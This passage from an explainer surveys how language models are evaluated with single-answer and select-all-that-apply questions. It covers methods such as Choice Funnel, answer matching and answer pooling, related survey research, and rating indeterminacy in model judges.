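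### Choice Funnel, step by step

Xu and colleagues also developed Choice Funnel, a method that builds the set one option at a time from letter probabilities.

1. Show the model the question with the options that remain, and read the probability of each letter.
2. Adjust the probabilities for the model's general preference for certain letters. The researchers estimated this preference by shuffling the options in 10% of the questions.
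3. Take the option with the highest adjusted probability. If it is "None of the above", stop without adding it.
4. Otherwise, add the option to the answer. If its probability is above 0.90, stop.
5. Remove the option from the list. After the first round, add "None of the above" as a new option. Then start again.

The method stops when the model is confident because the right options share the probability while several of them remain, and the last one gets nearly all of it. One sentence in the paper reverses this rule, so that the method stops when the probability falls below the threshold, but the pseudocode and the explanation both use the version given here.

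In this invented example, the key is again {A, C, D}.

| Round | A | B | C | D | E | None of the above | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.02 | – | Add A |
| 2 | – | 0.03 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.05 | Add C |
| 3 | – | 0.02 | – | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.05 | Add D and stop |

If the model had given A a probability of 0.95 in the first round, the method would have stopped with A alone. This is a real risk because models often give most of the probability to one of several right options. When the researchers removed the 0.90 rule, recall for Llama 3.1 8B rose from 56.2% to 85.8%, and exact match barely changed, falling from 19.9% to 19.5%. For this model, the rule mainly saved computation, roughly halving the number of times the model had to run. Exact match fell more for Bloomz 7B without the rule, from 20.2% to 12.2%.

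Xu and colleagues compared Choice Funnel with three other methods on the seven small models. The first selected every letter above a threshold, the second did the same after adjusting for letter preferences, and the third used a separate yes-or-no question for each option. Choice Funnel had the highest exact-match score on all seven models.

| Model | Letters above a threshold | Separate yes/no questions | Choice Funnel |
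|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 7B | 3.0% | 25.5% | 29.3% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 6.3% | 25.6% | 27.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.8% | 14.9% | 19.9% |
| Bloomz 7B | 11.3% | 11.9% | 20.2% |

The paper reports an average relative improvement of 29.87%, or about 4.6 percentage points, over yes-or-no questions for the five models without reasoning training. Choice Funnel also needed 64% fewer runs, because it runs the model about once for each right option, while the yes-or-no method runs it once for every option.

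The method needs access to letter probabilities and doesn't use written reasoning. It can improve the score of a model that answers directly, but it doesn't show which options a model would mark as correct if it reasoned first.

### Results from 2026

Huang, Lin and Lin (2026), in *TCMQA*, tested 29 open models with at most 15 billion parameters on 38,279 questions from licensing exams in traditional Chinese medicine. Each question has five options, and 2,386 questions have more than one right answer. The models had only 16 tokens to answer, so they couldn't write out their reasoning.

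Every model did worse on the questions with several right answers. The best, Qwen2.5-14B, scored 79.5% on single-answer questions and 55.0% on multi-answer ones. Part of the 24.5-point gap comes from guessing, which is easier with a single answer. Correcting both scores for random guessing, with 26 possible answer sets per multi-answer question, reduces the gap to about 21 points. The two groups also contain different questions, so one may cover harder material.

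The questions had 3.5 right answers on average.

| Model | Exact match | Precision | Recall | Options selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 55.0% | 92.4% | 90.4% | 3.40 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.1% | 76.3% | 83.4% | 3.82 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 12.1% | 74.2% | 77.2% | 3.61 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 4.9% | 81.3% | 42.2% | 1.84 |

Qwen2.5-14B selected about the right number of options, so stopping too early doesn't explain most of its errors. Qwen3.5-2B selected far too few options, while Gemma-3-12B selected slightly too many.

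The precision figures are less impressive than they look, because 70% of the options are correct on average. A model that always selected all five options would have 70% precision and 100% recall. OLMo-2-13B had only slightly higher precision and much lower recall.

*AbductionBench* (Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison using newer models. It tested them on sets of questions about the best explanation for some evidence. In one format, the model had to choose exactly one explanation, and in the other it could choose several. All eight models scored lower when they could choose several. GPT-5.6-Luna's score fell by 9 percentage points, Gemini-3.8-Flash's by between 4 and 7, and Qwen-3.5-2B's by 28.

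Some of these questions seem to have only one right answer in either format, such as which of four suspects stole an autographed second base from a display case. On those, a model can lose the point by selecting too many suspects rather than too few. Salimi and colleagues suggest that a model needs reliable confidence in each explanation to select all that apply, but only needs to rank the explanations to choose one. The smallest model's large loss may also reflect trouble with the answer format. On one dataset of causal questions, its exact match was 54.0% when it answered directly and 13.3% when it reasoned first.

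Models can also fail to rank the right options above the wrong ones. *MMDM* (Shen, Zong and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 decision models, which give only probabilities. It counted a multi-answer question as correct if every right option had a higher probability than every wrong one, so the models didn't have to decide how many to select. The best model did this on only 36.8% of the multi-answer questions, but it answered 76.0% of the single-answer questions correctly. The two groups contain different questions, and some option lists are very long, with up to 1,024 options across the benchmark. Still, the result shows that telling these models how many answers are right wouldn't solve the problem.

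#### When the question sounds like it wants one answer

A model may also give one letter because the wording of the question suggests that it should. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. In one of them, SecEval, 927 of the 2,189 questions have several right answers. The benchmark's general instructions are to give "the correct answers", but some questions are worded as if there were only one.

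Eight of the ten models in the audit produced readable answers on SecEval. These eight gave a single letter on 10.1% to 33.0% of the 927 multi-answer questions. SecEval gives no credit for a partly correct set, so all of these answers were certain to score zero. Gemma-4-31B had the highest rate, with single-letter answers on about 306 multi-answer questions, or 14% of the benchmark.

These single letters are weak evidence of what the models believed. A model that follows the wording of the question may accept three options and still give only the best one, just as it would on a single-choice question. Test authors can avoid this by stating in every question that more than one option may be correct.

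Other settings can affect scores even more. SecEval's original code limits answers to five tokens. The service that hosted GPT-5.4 rejected any limit below 16, so every request failed, and the model scored 0.3% from letters that happened to appear in the error messages. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

### A safety test that uses the format

The Virology Capabilities Test measures whether a model can help with practical problems in a virology laboratory. Developers use it to judge whether a model could assist someone trying to cause harm. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each question in the recommended format has four to ten statements, and the model must select every correct statement and no others. The language model Beam scored 52%, tying with DeepSeek V4 Pro for third place among 13 models, while human experts scored 21.1%. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored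 about 54% without Codex, the company's coding tool, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*.

Select-all-that-apply questions suit a safety test in one respect, because a model can't score 50% by guessing or by eliminating a few weak options. Four statements allow 15 possible answers, and ten allow 1,023.

Exact match can give false reassurance on a test of dangerous knowledge, though, because a low score suggests that the model is safe. A model that selects only three of four true statements about a failed experiment scores zero, although those three could be enough to help someone fix it. If models tend to select too few options, their scores will understate what they know. Developers could check for this by reporting precision and recall alongside exact match.

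### Why models accept too much and select too little

The results on select-all questions seem to conflict with those of the earlier true-or-false experiments. When GPT-4o and six other models judged MMLU options one at a time, they accepted many of the wrong ones. But when models choose from a list, they usually leave out correct options.

The experiments differed in several ways. SATA-Bench includes both formats, so its results help separate the causes.

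| | MMLU options, one at a time | SATA-Bench options, one at a time | SATA-Bench options in a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Say whether a statement is true | Say whether an option answers the question correctly | Select all the correct answers |
| Right options in the key | One | Two or more | Two or more |
| Wrong options | Written to seem plausible | Mostly random labels | Mostly random labels |
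| Models | Seven, up to GPT-4o | Seven small open models | The same seven |
| Result | 27–58% of wrong options accepted | Precision 40–80%, recall 43–90% | Precision 66–88%, recall 31–53% |

The two SATA-Bench columns have the same models, questions and answer keys. When Xu and colleagues switched from the list to separate questions, precision fell for all seven models and recall rose for six. The models accepted more right options and more wrong ones. The format alone can therefore make a model accept more or fewer options, so the two findings don't conflict.

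A model can select too many options in one format and too few in another without changing how it ranks them. Suppose its support for the five options is 0.9 for A, 0.7 for C, 0.6 for D, 0.5 for B and 0.1 for E, and the correct answers are A, C and D. If the model sees one option at a time and answers "yes" to anything above 0.4, it accepts A, B, C and D, which is one too many. If it lists only options above 0.65, it selects A and C, which is one too few. The ranking is perfect in both cases, and only the threshold differs. This would also explain why stating the number of correct answers helps so much, since the model can then select its top three without a threshold.

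The reason for the higher threshold in a list is less certain. For the seven small models, part of the reason is that the right options share the same letter probability. But this can't explain why 18 of the 20 larger models, which wrote their lists out after reasoning, also selected too few options on average. Xu and colleagues suspect that models have learned a bias toward single answers because most training and test questions have only one right answer, but they didn't test this by training a model on select-all questions.

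The plausibility of the wrong options also matters. Four of the small models had lower recall than precision even when they judged each option separately, which suggests that they still accepted too few options. Many of SATA-Bench's wrong options are easy to reject, like "sugar" for a news item about wheat. MMLU's are more plausible, so a model that tends to answer "yes" may be more likely to accept them.

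The models also differ greatly. With separate questions, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B had 89.5% recall but only 40.3% precision and 0.1% exact match. Its answers were off by an average of 5.7 options per question, about the number of wrong options in a typical question, so it must have said "yes" to almost everything.

Asking about each option separately isn't reliably better or worse than asking for a list. In SATA-Bench, separate questions raised exact match for six of the seven models, compared with a threshold on letter probabilities. In *When Multiple Choices Are Correct*, they lowered it in eight of nine combinations of decision model and dataset. A tester who wants to know which options a model accepts should try both formats. If the model accepts an option in one format and omits it in the other, its support for that option probably lies between the two formats' thresholds.

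### What survey researchers found

Survey researchers have studied the same choice of format with people. They use "forced choice" to mean a set of yes-or-no questions in which people must answer about every item. This is nearly the opposite of a forced-choice prompt, which allows a model only one option.

Pew Research Center's *When Online Survey Respondents Only ‘Select Some That Apply’* describes a randomized experiment with 4,581 US adults in 2018. The survey asked whether they or their families had experienced any of 12 unwelcome events. Half the participants ticked items on a list, and the other half answered "yes" or "no" to each. For all 12 events, the share of participants reporting the event was higher in the yes-or-no format, by an average of 8 percentage points.

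| Event | Ticked on a list | Answered "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Denied coverage by a health insurer | 13% | 19% |
| Overcharged by a mechanic or home repairman | 36% | 52% |
| Lost a job and struggled to find another (self or family) | 51% | 63% |

Pew considered two explanations for the difference. People who see a long list may tick a few items and move on, which would make the list figures too low. Or people may tend to agree with whatever a question asks, which would make the yes-or-no figures too high. Pew favored the first explanation because people rarely claim embarrassing or upsetting experiences that they haven't had. It also reduced the tendency to agree by replacing a plain "yes" with answers such as "Yes, has happened to me". Pew now uses yes-or-no questions instead of lists in its online surveys whenever possible.

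The events ranked in almost the same order, from most to least common, in both formats. This fits the idea that the format moves a threshold and leaves the ranking mostly intact.

Pew's argument for the higher figures doesn't apply to language models. A model has no obvious reason to avoid claiming that a distractor is true. A test also has an answer key, so the extra "yes" answers can be checked, and many of those on SATA-Bench were wrong.

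Other survey studies find an effect in the same direction but differ on its size. Smyth, Christian and Dillman (2008), in *Does “Yes or No” on the Telephone Mean the Same…*, cite experiments in which people endorsed significantly more options when they had to answer "yes" or "no" to each. *Comparing Select-All-That-Apply with Two Yes/No Item Formats*, by the user experience research company MeasuringU, reports that layout matters. The differences were between 0.05% and 1.6% in three studies that put the yes-or-no items together in a grid, but between 3.1% and 24% when each item was a separate question. MeasuringU argues that it would be premature for its field to adopt Pew's policy. Its peer-reviewed article, *Comparison of Select-All-That-Apply Items with Yes/No Forced Choice Items*, found no difference in selection rates when both formats used grids.

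A prompt can reproduce the separate questions by asking about each option in its own conversation, or the grid by showing all the options and asking for a verdict on each. If models behaved like the people in these studies, a grid would lead to about as many selections as an ordinary list. In the closest test, SATA-Bench instructed models to evaluate each option individually, and they selected even fewer options than usual. Their average shortfall grew from 0.25 to 0.64 options per question, though the prompt's opening request for "the best answer" may have caused that.

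## What a forced choice loses and what it preserves

Raters who may give only one answer must leave out any others they would accept. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) models mathematically what this hides. The paper studies people and language models that rate text, for instance by answering "Yes" or "No" to whether a comment is toxic. Developers often use a language model as the judge and pick the one whose ratings agree best with people's.

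In their model, each rater has a response set, which contains every rating the rater finds reasonable. This is the endorsement set under another name. With two possible ratings, a rater can accept only Yes, only No, or both. A rater who accepts both must still pick one, and a matrix F gives the probability of each pick from each set:

| | Accepts only Yes | Accepts only No | Accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
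| Answers Yes | 1 | 0 | f |
| Answers No | 0 | 1 | 1 − f |

The answers that a tester observes are then

O = F(Lθ)

where θ lists the share of raters with each response set and O lists the share giving each answer. L is an error matrix for lapses of attention, such as overlooking a rating that one would accept on a careful reading. (Guerdan and colleagues call it E, which here already stands for the endorsement set.) Without lapses, the formula reduces to

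share answering Yes = share accepting only Yes + f × share accepting both

### Different raters, identical answers

Suppose 100 people rate one comment, and anyone who accepts both ratings picks at random, so f = 0.5. These three groups would be expected to give the same answers:

| Accept only Yes | Accept only No | Accept both | Answer Yes | Accept Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
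| 25 | 25 | 50 | 50 | 75 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

The first group is split into two camps, while everyone in the last group agrees that either rating is reasonable. If a website removes comments when at least 60% of people think "toxic" is a reasonable rating, it should keep this comment based on the first group's views and remove it based on the views of either of the other two. The forced answers split 50 to 50 in all three groups, and adding more raters would only confirm that split.

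Asking the same raters twice would help tell the groups apart if raters who accept both ratings pick at random. Nobody in the first group would change their answer, but about half of the last group would. However, repeated asking can't distinguish someone who accepts both ratings but always answers "Yes" from someone who accepts only Yes.

Guerdan and colleagues prove that infinitely many distributions of response sets fit the same forced answers unless the task is fully specified. Adding a third option, "Maybe", fully specifies the toxicity task if raters must choose it whenever both ratings seem reasonable, because each answer then corresponds to one response set.

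Two language models can have the same accuracy even if their reasoning supports different sets of options. Suppose both answer 100 single-choice questions. The first model's reasoning supports only the correct option on 70 questions and only a wrong option on the other 30. The second model's reasoning supports only the correct option on 40 questions. On the other 60, it supports both the correct option and a wrong one, and the model picks between them at random. Both models have an expected score of 70.

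A person who reviewed every accepted option would find the right one on 70 questions with the first model and on all 100 with the second. But the second model also accepts a wrong option on 60 questions, compared with 30 for the first. The second model would therefore be better for drawing up a shortlist and possibly worse for catching other people's mistakes.

### The cost of choosing a judge by its forced answers

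In the first version of their paper, Guerdan and colleagues tested five language models as judges of toxicity. The judge selected in the usual way performed 34% worse than the one selected with their method. The final version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025), covers 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models, and reports a performance loss of up to 31%.

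The tasks included judging whether a summary is fluent and factually consistent. The researchers compared how well each judge would do in practice, either at matching people's decisions about which texts to block or at estimating how many texts have a certain property.

The existing human ratings were forced choices, so the raters' response sets, meaning all the options they would have accepted, were unknown. Guerdan and colleagues had to assume a probability, β, that a rater who gave the negative rating would also have accepted the positive one. They varied β over the range they had estimated for the judges, which for fluency was about 0.1 to 0.53. If half the forced-choice ratings are "fluent", the share accepting "fluent" is 0.5 + 0.5β, which is 55% at the low end and about 77% at the high end.

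The 31% is therefore the largest loss under assumed human behavior, and some of the judges were older models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo. The loss was avoidable in some conditions. One forced-choice measure, which compares the full spread of human ratings with the judge's, did almost as well as the response-set method until β reached about 0.2 to 0.3. On a task about whether one sentence follows from another, a common agreement measure led to the same choice of judge as the practical test.

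On fluency, by contrast, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored best on one agreement measure, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the best estimate of how many texts were fluent. Choosing GPT-3.5 Turbo instead added 28 percentage points of error to the estimate.

When the researchers had both a forced choice and a response set for just 100 items, they could estimate F and choose judges almost as well as with complete response sets. This assumes that all human raters pick from a given set in the same way. The assumption would be unsafe across language models, since some tend to pick the first of several identical options and others the last, so a tester should estimate F separately for each model.

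### The case for one letter

Single letters are easy to mark, and any two testers with the same letters and the same key will get the same score. Balepur and colleagues criticize multiple choice at length but don't want to abandon it. They point out that the main alternative, in which people or models judge answers to typical user requests, is hard to extend to every subject, hard to reproduce and easy to game. Response sets also take raters more work, because they have to consider every option instead of stopping at the first good one.

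A single-letter answer also needs no threshold for deciding which options to accept. On a select-all question scored by exact match, two models can both rank the only right option first and still score zero, one because it also accepts a distractor and the other because it accepts nothing. Both would be right if they had to give a single letter, which suits a tester who only wants to know whether a model can tell the best option from the rest.

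Repeated forced choices can recover the model's whole ranking of the options. The tester removes the chosen option and asks again, which takes three rounds for four options. These rounds don't show which options the model finds acceptable unless the tester also lets it decline, as Choice Funnel does by adding "None of the above".

Many real decisions allow only one action. An ambulance can take a patient to only one hospital, so a model that manages the dispatch must name one. If two hospitals are equally suitable, the patient is no worse off whichever one the model names. A model that answered with a list would leave the decision to someone else. The list would be useful only if the first hospital couldn't take the patient, for example because it was full.

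### What a wrong letter reveals

Ordinary scoring treats all wrong letters alike, so it also discards information that the forced choice preserves. Fei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) measured this loss in *Every Wrong Answer Counts*, using 189 language models and 31,554 questions from 14 benchmarks.

They started from a formula that the statistician R. Darrell Bock published in 1972 for human tests. If x is the ability of the test-taker, the probability of choosing option k is

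p(k) = exp(aₖx + cₖ) / Σ exp(aₘx + cₘ)

where the sum covers all the options. The number cₖ sets how attractive the option is in general, and aₖ sets how its appeal changes with ability. Take an invented question with three options: the right answer (a = 1), a near miss (a = 0) and an absurd option (a = −1), with c = 0 for all three.

| Ability | Right answer | Near miss | Absurd option | Near misses among wrong answers |
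|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 9% | 24% | 67% | 27% |
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% | 50% |
| 1 | 67% | 24% | 9% | 73% |

A model that picks a nearly correct option is probably stronger than one that picks an absurd one, although both score zero. Fei and colleagues added terms for how sharply a model concentrates its probability, which answer positions it favors, and how it guesses when a question is too hard.

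Knowing which wrong option a model preferred added 101% to the Fisher information per question, a measure of how precisely an answer estimates the model's ability. About 50 questions scored this way would estimate a model's ability as precisely as 100 marked only right or wrong.

The extra information is most useful on short tests and helps much less on long ones. With the full set of questions, a ranking based only on right and wrong had a correlation of 0.979 with the ranking based on all the information. A ranking based only on the wrong answers also had a high correlation, 0.943, though it may draw indirectly on correctness, because which questions a model gets wrong is a clue to its ability. With 41 well-chosen questions, the method largely preserved the ranking from all 31,554 (a Kendall correlation of 0.85).

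The study also supports single-choice tests in general. For 48 of the models, the researchers had scores from Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies to open-ended requests. Plain accuracy correlated at 0.866 with those scores, and the option-level method raised the correlation to 0.920. The study used only the models' probabilities for the first letter, with no written reasoning or replies, yet the resulting ranking was close to the one from people's votes.

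None of this recovers the endorsement set, because the options compete for probability here too.

### Explanations, penalties and elimination

In one question that Balepur and colleagues discuss, Ash failed a test and then redeemed themselves by retaking it. The options for how Ash will feel are (A) relieved, (B) accomplished and (C) proud. The answer marked correct is B, but people rated C the most plausible. All three are reasonable, and no expert could establish that Ash feels more accomplished than proud.

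Balepur and colleagues would keep multiple choice for tests of comprehension and objective facts, and they propose two formats for other tests. In one, the model sees no options and writes a short answer. In the other, it chooses an option and explains why, so a model that answers "proud" for a good reason could earn partial credit. They acknowledge the second format needs a reliable way to score explanations, which testers don't yet have.

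They also suggest three scoring rules from education research:

| Rule | What the model does | What the tester learns |
|---|---|---|
| Probability scoring | States its confidence in each option | How the model divides its confidence |
| Negative marking | Answers or abstains, and loses points for a wrong answer | Whether the model was sure enough to answer |
| Elimination scoring | Removes wrong options until it is unsure | Which options the model couldn't rule out |

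Such rules are rare in tests for people, partly because they can cause anxiety, but Balepur and colleagues think it is fine to stress language models.

Probability scoring has the same 50/50 problem if the confidences must add up to one. Negative marking does little to address multiple endorsements. On a four-option question, a penalty of one third of a point for a wrong answer gives blind guessing an expected score of zero, since 1/4 × 1 − 3/4 × 1/3 = 0. But if a model has narrowed the options to two and finds them equally likely to be the key, it can expect 1/2 × 1 − 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/3 of a point, so it should still pick one.

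Elimination scoring comes closest to revealing the endorsement set. A model that accepts A and C would eliminate B and D and stop. It may also keep options it is unsure about, so the remaining options can include more than the endorsement set.

### Answers without options

*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (Chandak, Goel and colleagues, 2025) develops the short-answer idea into a full method. The model receives only the question and answers in its own words, so it never has to choose one letter when its reasoning supports two options. A second model then checks whether the answer means the same thing as a reference answer.

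The researchers compared methods on Qwen2.5-7B's answers to hard math problems, using answers that a program could check for correctness. They measured each method's agreement with the program on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 0.26 |
| DeepSeek-V3 judges the answer without a reference | 0.72 |
| Qwen3 with 1.7 billion parameters compares the answer with a reference | 0.97 |
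| DeepSeek-V3 compares the answer with a reference | 0.98 |

Another method showed the model one option at a time and asked whether that option was correct. This method did better than ordinary multiple choice but far worse than answer matching.

In 85% of the multiple-choice errors, the model chose the right option but couldn't produce the right answer without options. Whether these are errors depends on what the tester wants to measure. The researchers used the correctness of the free answer as the ground truth, which gave a method that uses the free answer a large advantage over one that gives the model a different task. The 0.26 figure shows that choosing and producing an answer are different skills, but it doesn't show that multiple choice is a bad measure of choosing.

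The options can also reveal the answer. Chandak and colleagues trained a small model to pick the right option without seeing the question, and it was right on 41% of MMLU-Pro questions, where guessing would give 10%. On GoldenSwag it reached 93%. A model can learn to use clues in the options, but ordinary models don't necessarily do so.

Chandak and colleagues found that answer matching cost no more than multiple choice in practice and changed the ranking of several models. Its main restriction is that a reader must be able to infer one specific answer from the question alone. Testers therefore have to rewrite or leave out questions like "Which of the following is true?"

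The method also doesn't solve the problem of several right answers. If the question is "Name a planet with rings" and the reference answer is "Saturn", a model that answers "Uranus" is right but doesn't match. If a model answers "Saturn and Uranus", it's unclear whether the matcher should accept the extra answer. Chandak and colleagues suggest giving the matcher a list of all the correct answers, which would fix this when someone can write a complete list, but nobody can write one for Ash's feelings.

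### Pooling the options

In answer pooling, Eltahir and colleagues have a model match several questions to one combined list of options, using each option only once. The answers are still letters that are simple to mark, but guessing is almost useless. With N questions and M options, the chance of guessing every answer correctly is (M − N)!/M!. For five questions and 20 options, that is about 1 in 1.9 million, compared with 1 in 1,024 for five separate four-option questions.

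The researchers use the term "elimination credit" for the accuracy a model loses through pooling, meaning the part of its ordinary score that came from ruling out weak options. A tester can make the same questions harder by pooling more of them together. When the groups grew from three questions to six, the share of groups that Qwen3-32B answered entirely correctly fell from 35% to 9%, while its accuracy per question fell only from 70% to 64%.

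With pooling, the model still gives one letter per question, so its answer doesn't show whether it also accepted other options. Pooling can also create new ties, because an option written for one question may answer another. When Eltahir and colleagues had three models look for such overlaps, at least two named a second fitting option for 7.5% of the QuALITY questions. The rule against reusing options can settle some ties. If X and Y both fit the first question but only X fits the second, the first answer has to be Y. The reason for choosing Y over X then comes from the second question.

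The researchers also removed the right answers from some multiple-choice questions. They compared listing "none of these" as an option with only saying in the instructions that the model could answer "none". On the questions with no right answer, Qwen3-8B picked a wrong one 46% of the time when "none of these" was listed and 98% of the time when only the instructions mentioned it. A tester who wants models to report a problem with the options should therefore include that response in the list.

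### Four smaller changes

A tester can also keep the existing questions and change only what the model has to return. For example, when asked which planet has rings (A. Saturn, B. Mars, C. Uranus, D. Venus), the model might accept both A and C but slightly prefer A.

| Format | Ideal response | Added cost | What it recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Best answer" wording | A | Rewriting the question once | The top choice |
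| An option for "more than one is correct" | More than one | One extra option | Whether E has several members |
| A letter plus a set | A; accepts A and C | A few more words per reply | The top choice and E |
| A verdict on every option | A yes, B no, C yes, D no | A longer reply, or one run per option | E and the rejected options |

**"Best answer" wording** takes the least effort but recovers the least information, because the letter doesn't show whether the model accepted other options. It also doesn't suit this question, since neither Saturn nor Uranus is a better example of a planet with rings unless the question asks for the most prominent rings.

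**An option for "more than one is correct"** works like "Maybe" in the toxicity task, and a program can still mark it. With two options, it identifies the response set completely if there is also a "none" option. With four options, 11 different sets contain two or more members, and this answer doesn't distinguish between them. It also hides which option the model would have chosen, so new scores aren't comparable with old ones. Models may avoid it or overuse it, as they do with "None of the above". Listing "none of these" made ten of the eleven models that Eltahir and colleagues tested more likely to decline questions that had a right answer.

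With **a letter plus a set**, the model gives its best answer and then lists every option it would accept as correct. This keeps the old score and adds the information that a single letter leaves out. A program can compare the letter with the set, so no second model is needed to interpret the reasoning. The set still depends on the model's threshold for accepting an option, and a model may list only the letter it has just given because that looks consistent. Asking for the set first avoids this second problem but may change which letter the model chooses.

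Asking for a verdict on every option gives the fullest record, because it separates options the model rejected from those it never evaluated. It doesn't show which accepted option the model would choose, and a model that tends to answer "yes" can accept too many.

For most tests, asking for one letter on every question and the full set of acceptable options on a random sample would be a reasonable compromise. The experiments with judges suggest that 100 questions can be enough to correct an overall estimate, but they wouldn't show precisely how often one model accepts several options. If the model accepted several on 15 of the 100, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 23%. The tester would also have to ask for the letter and the set in the same reply to learn which letters were unresolved choices, since a model may accept different options when it answers the question again.
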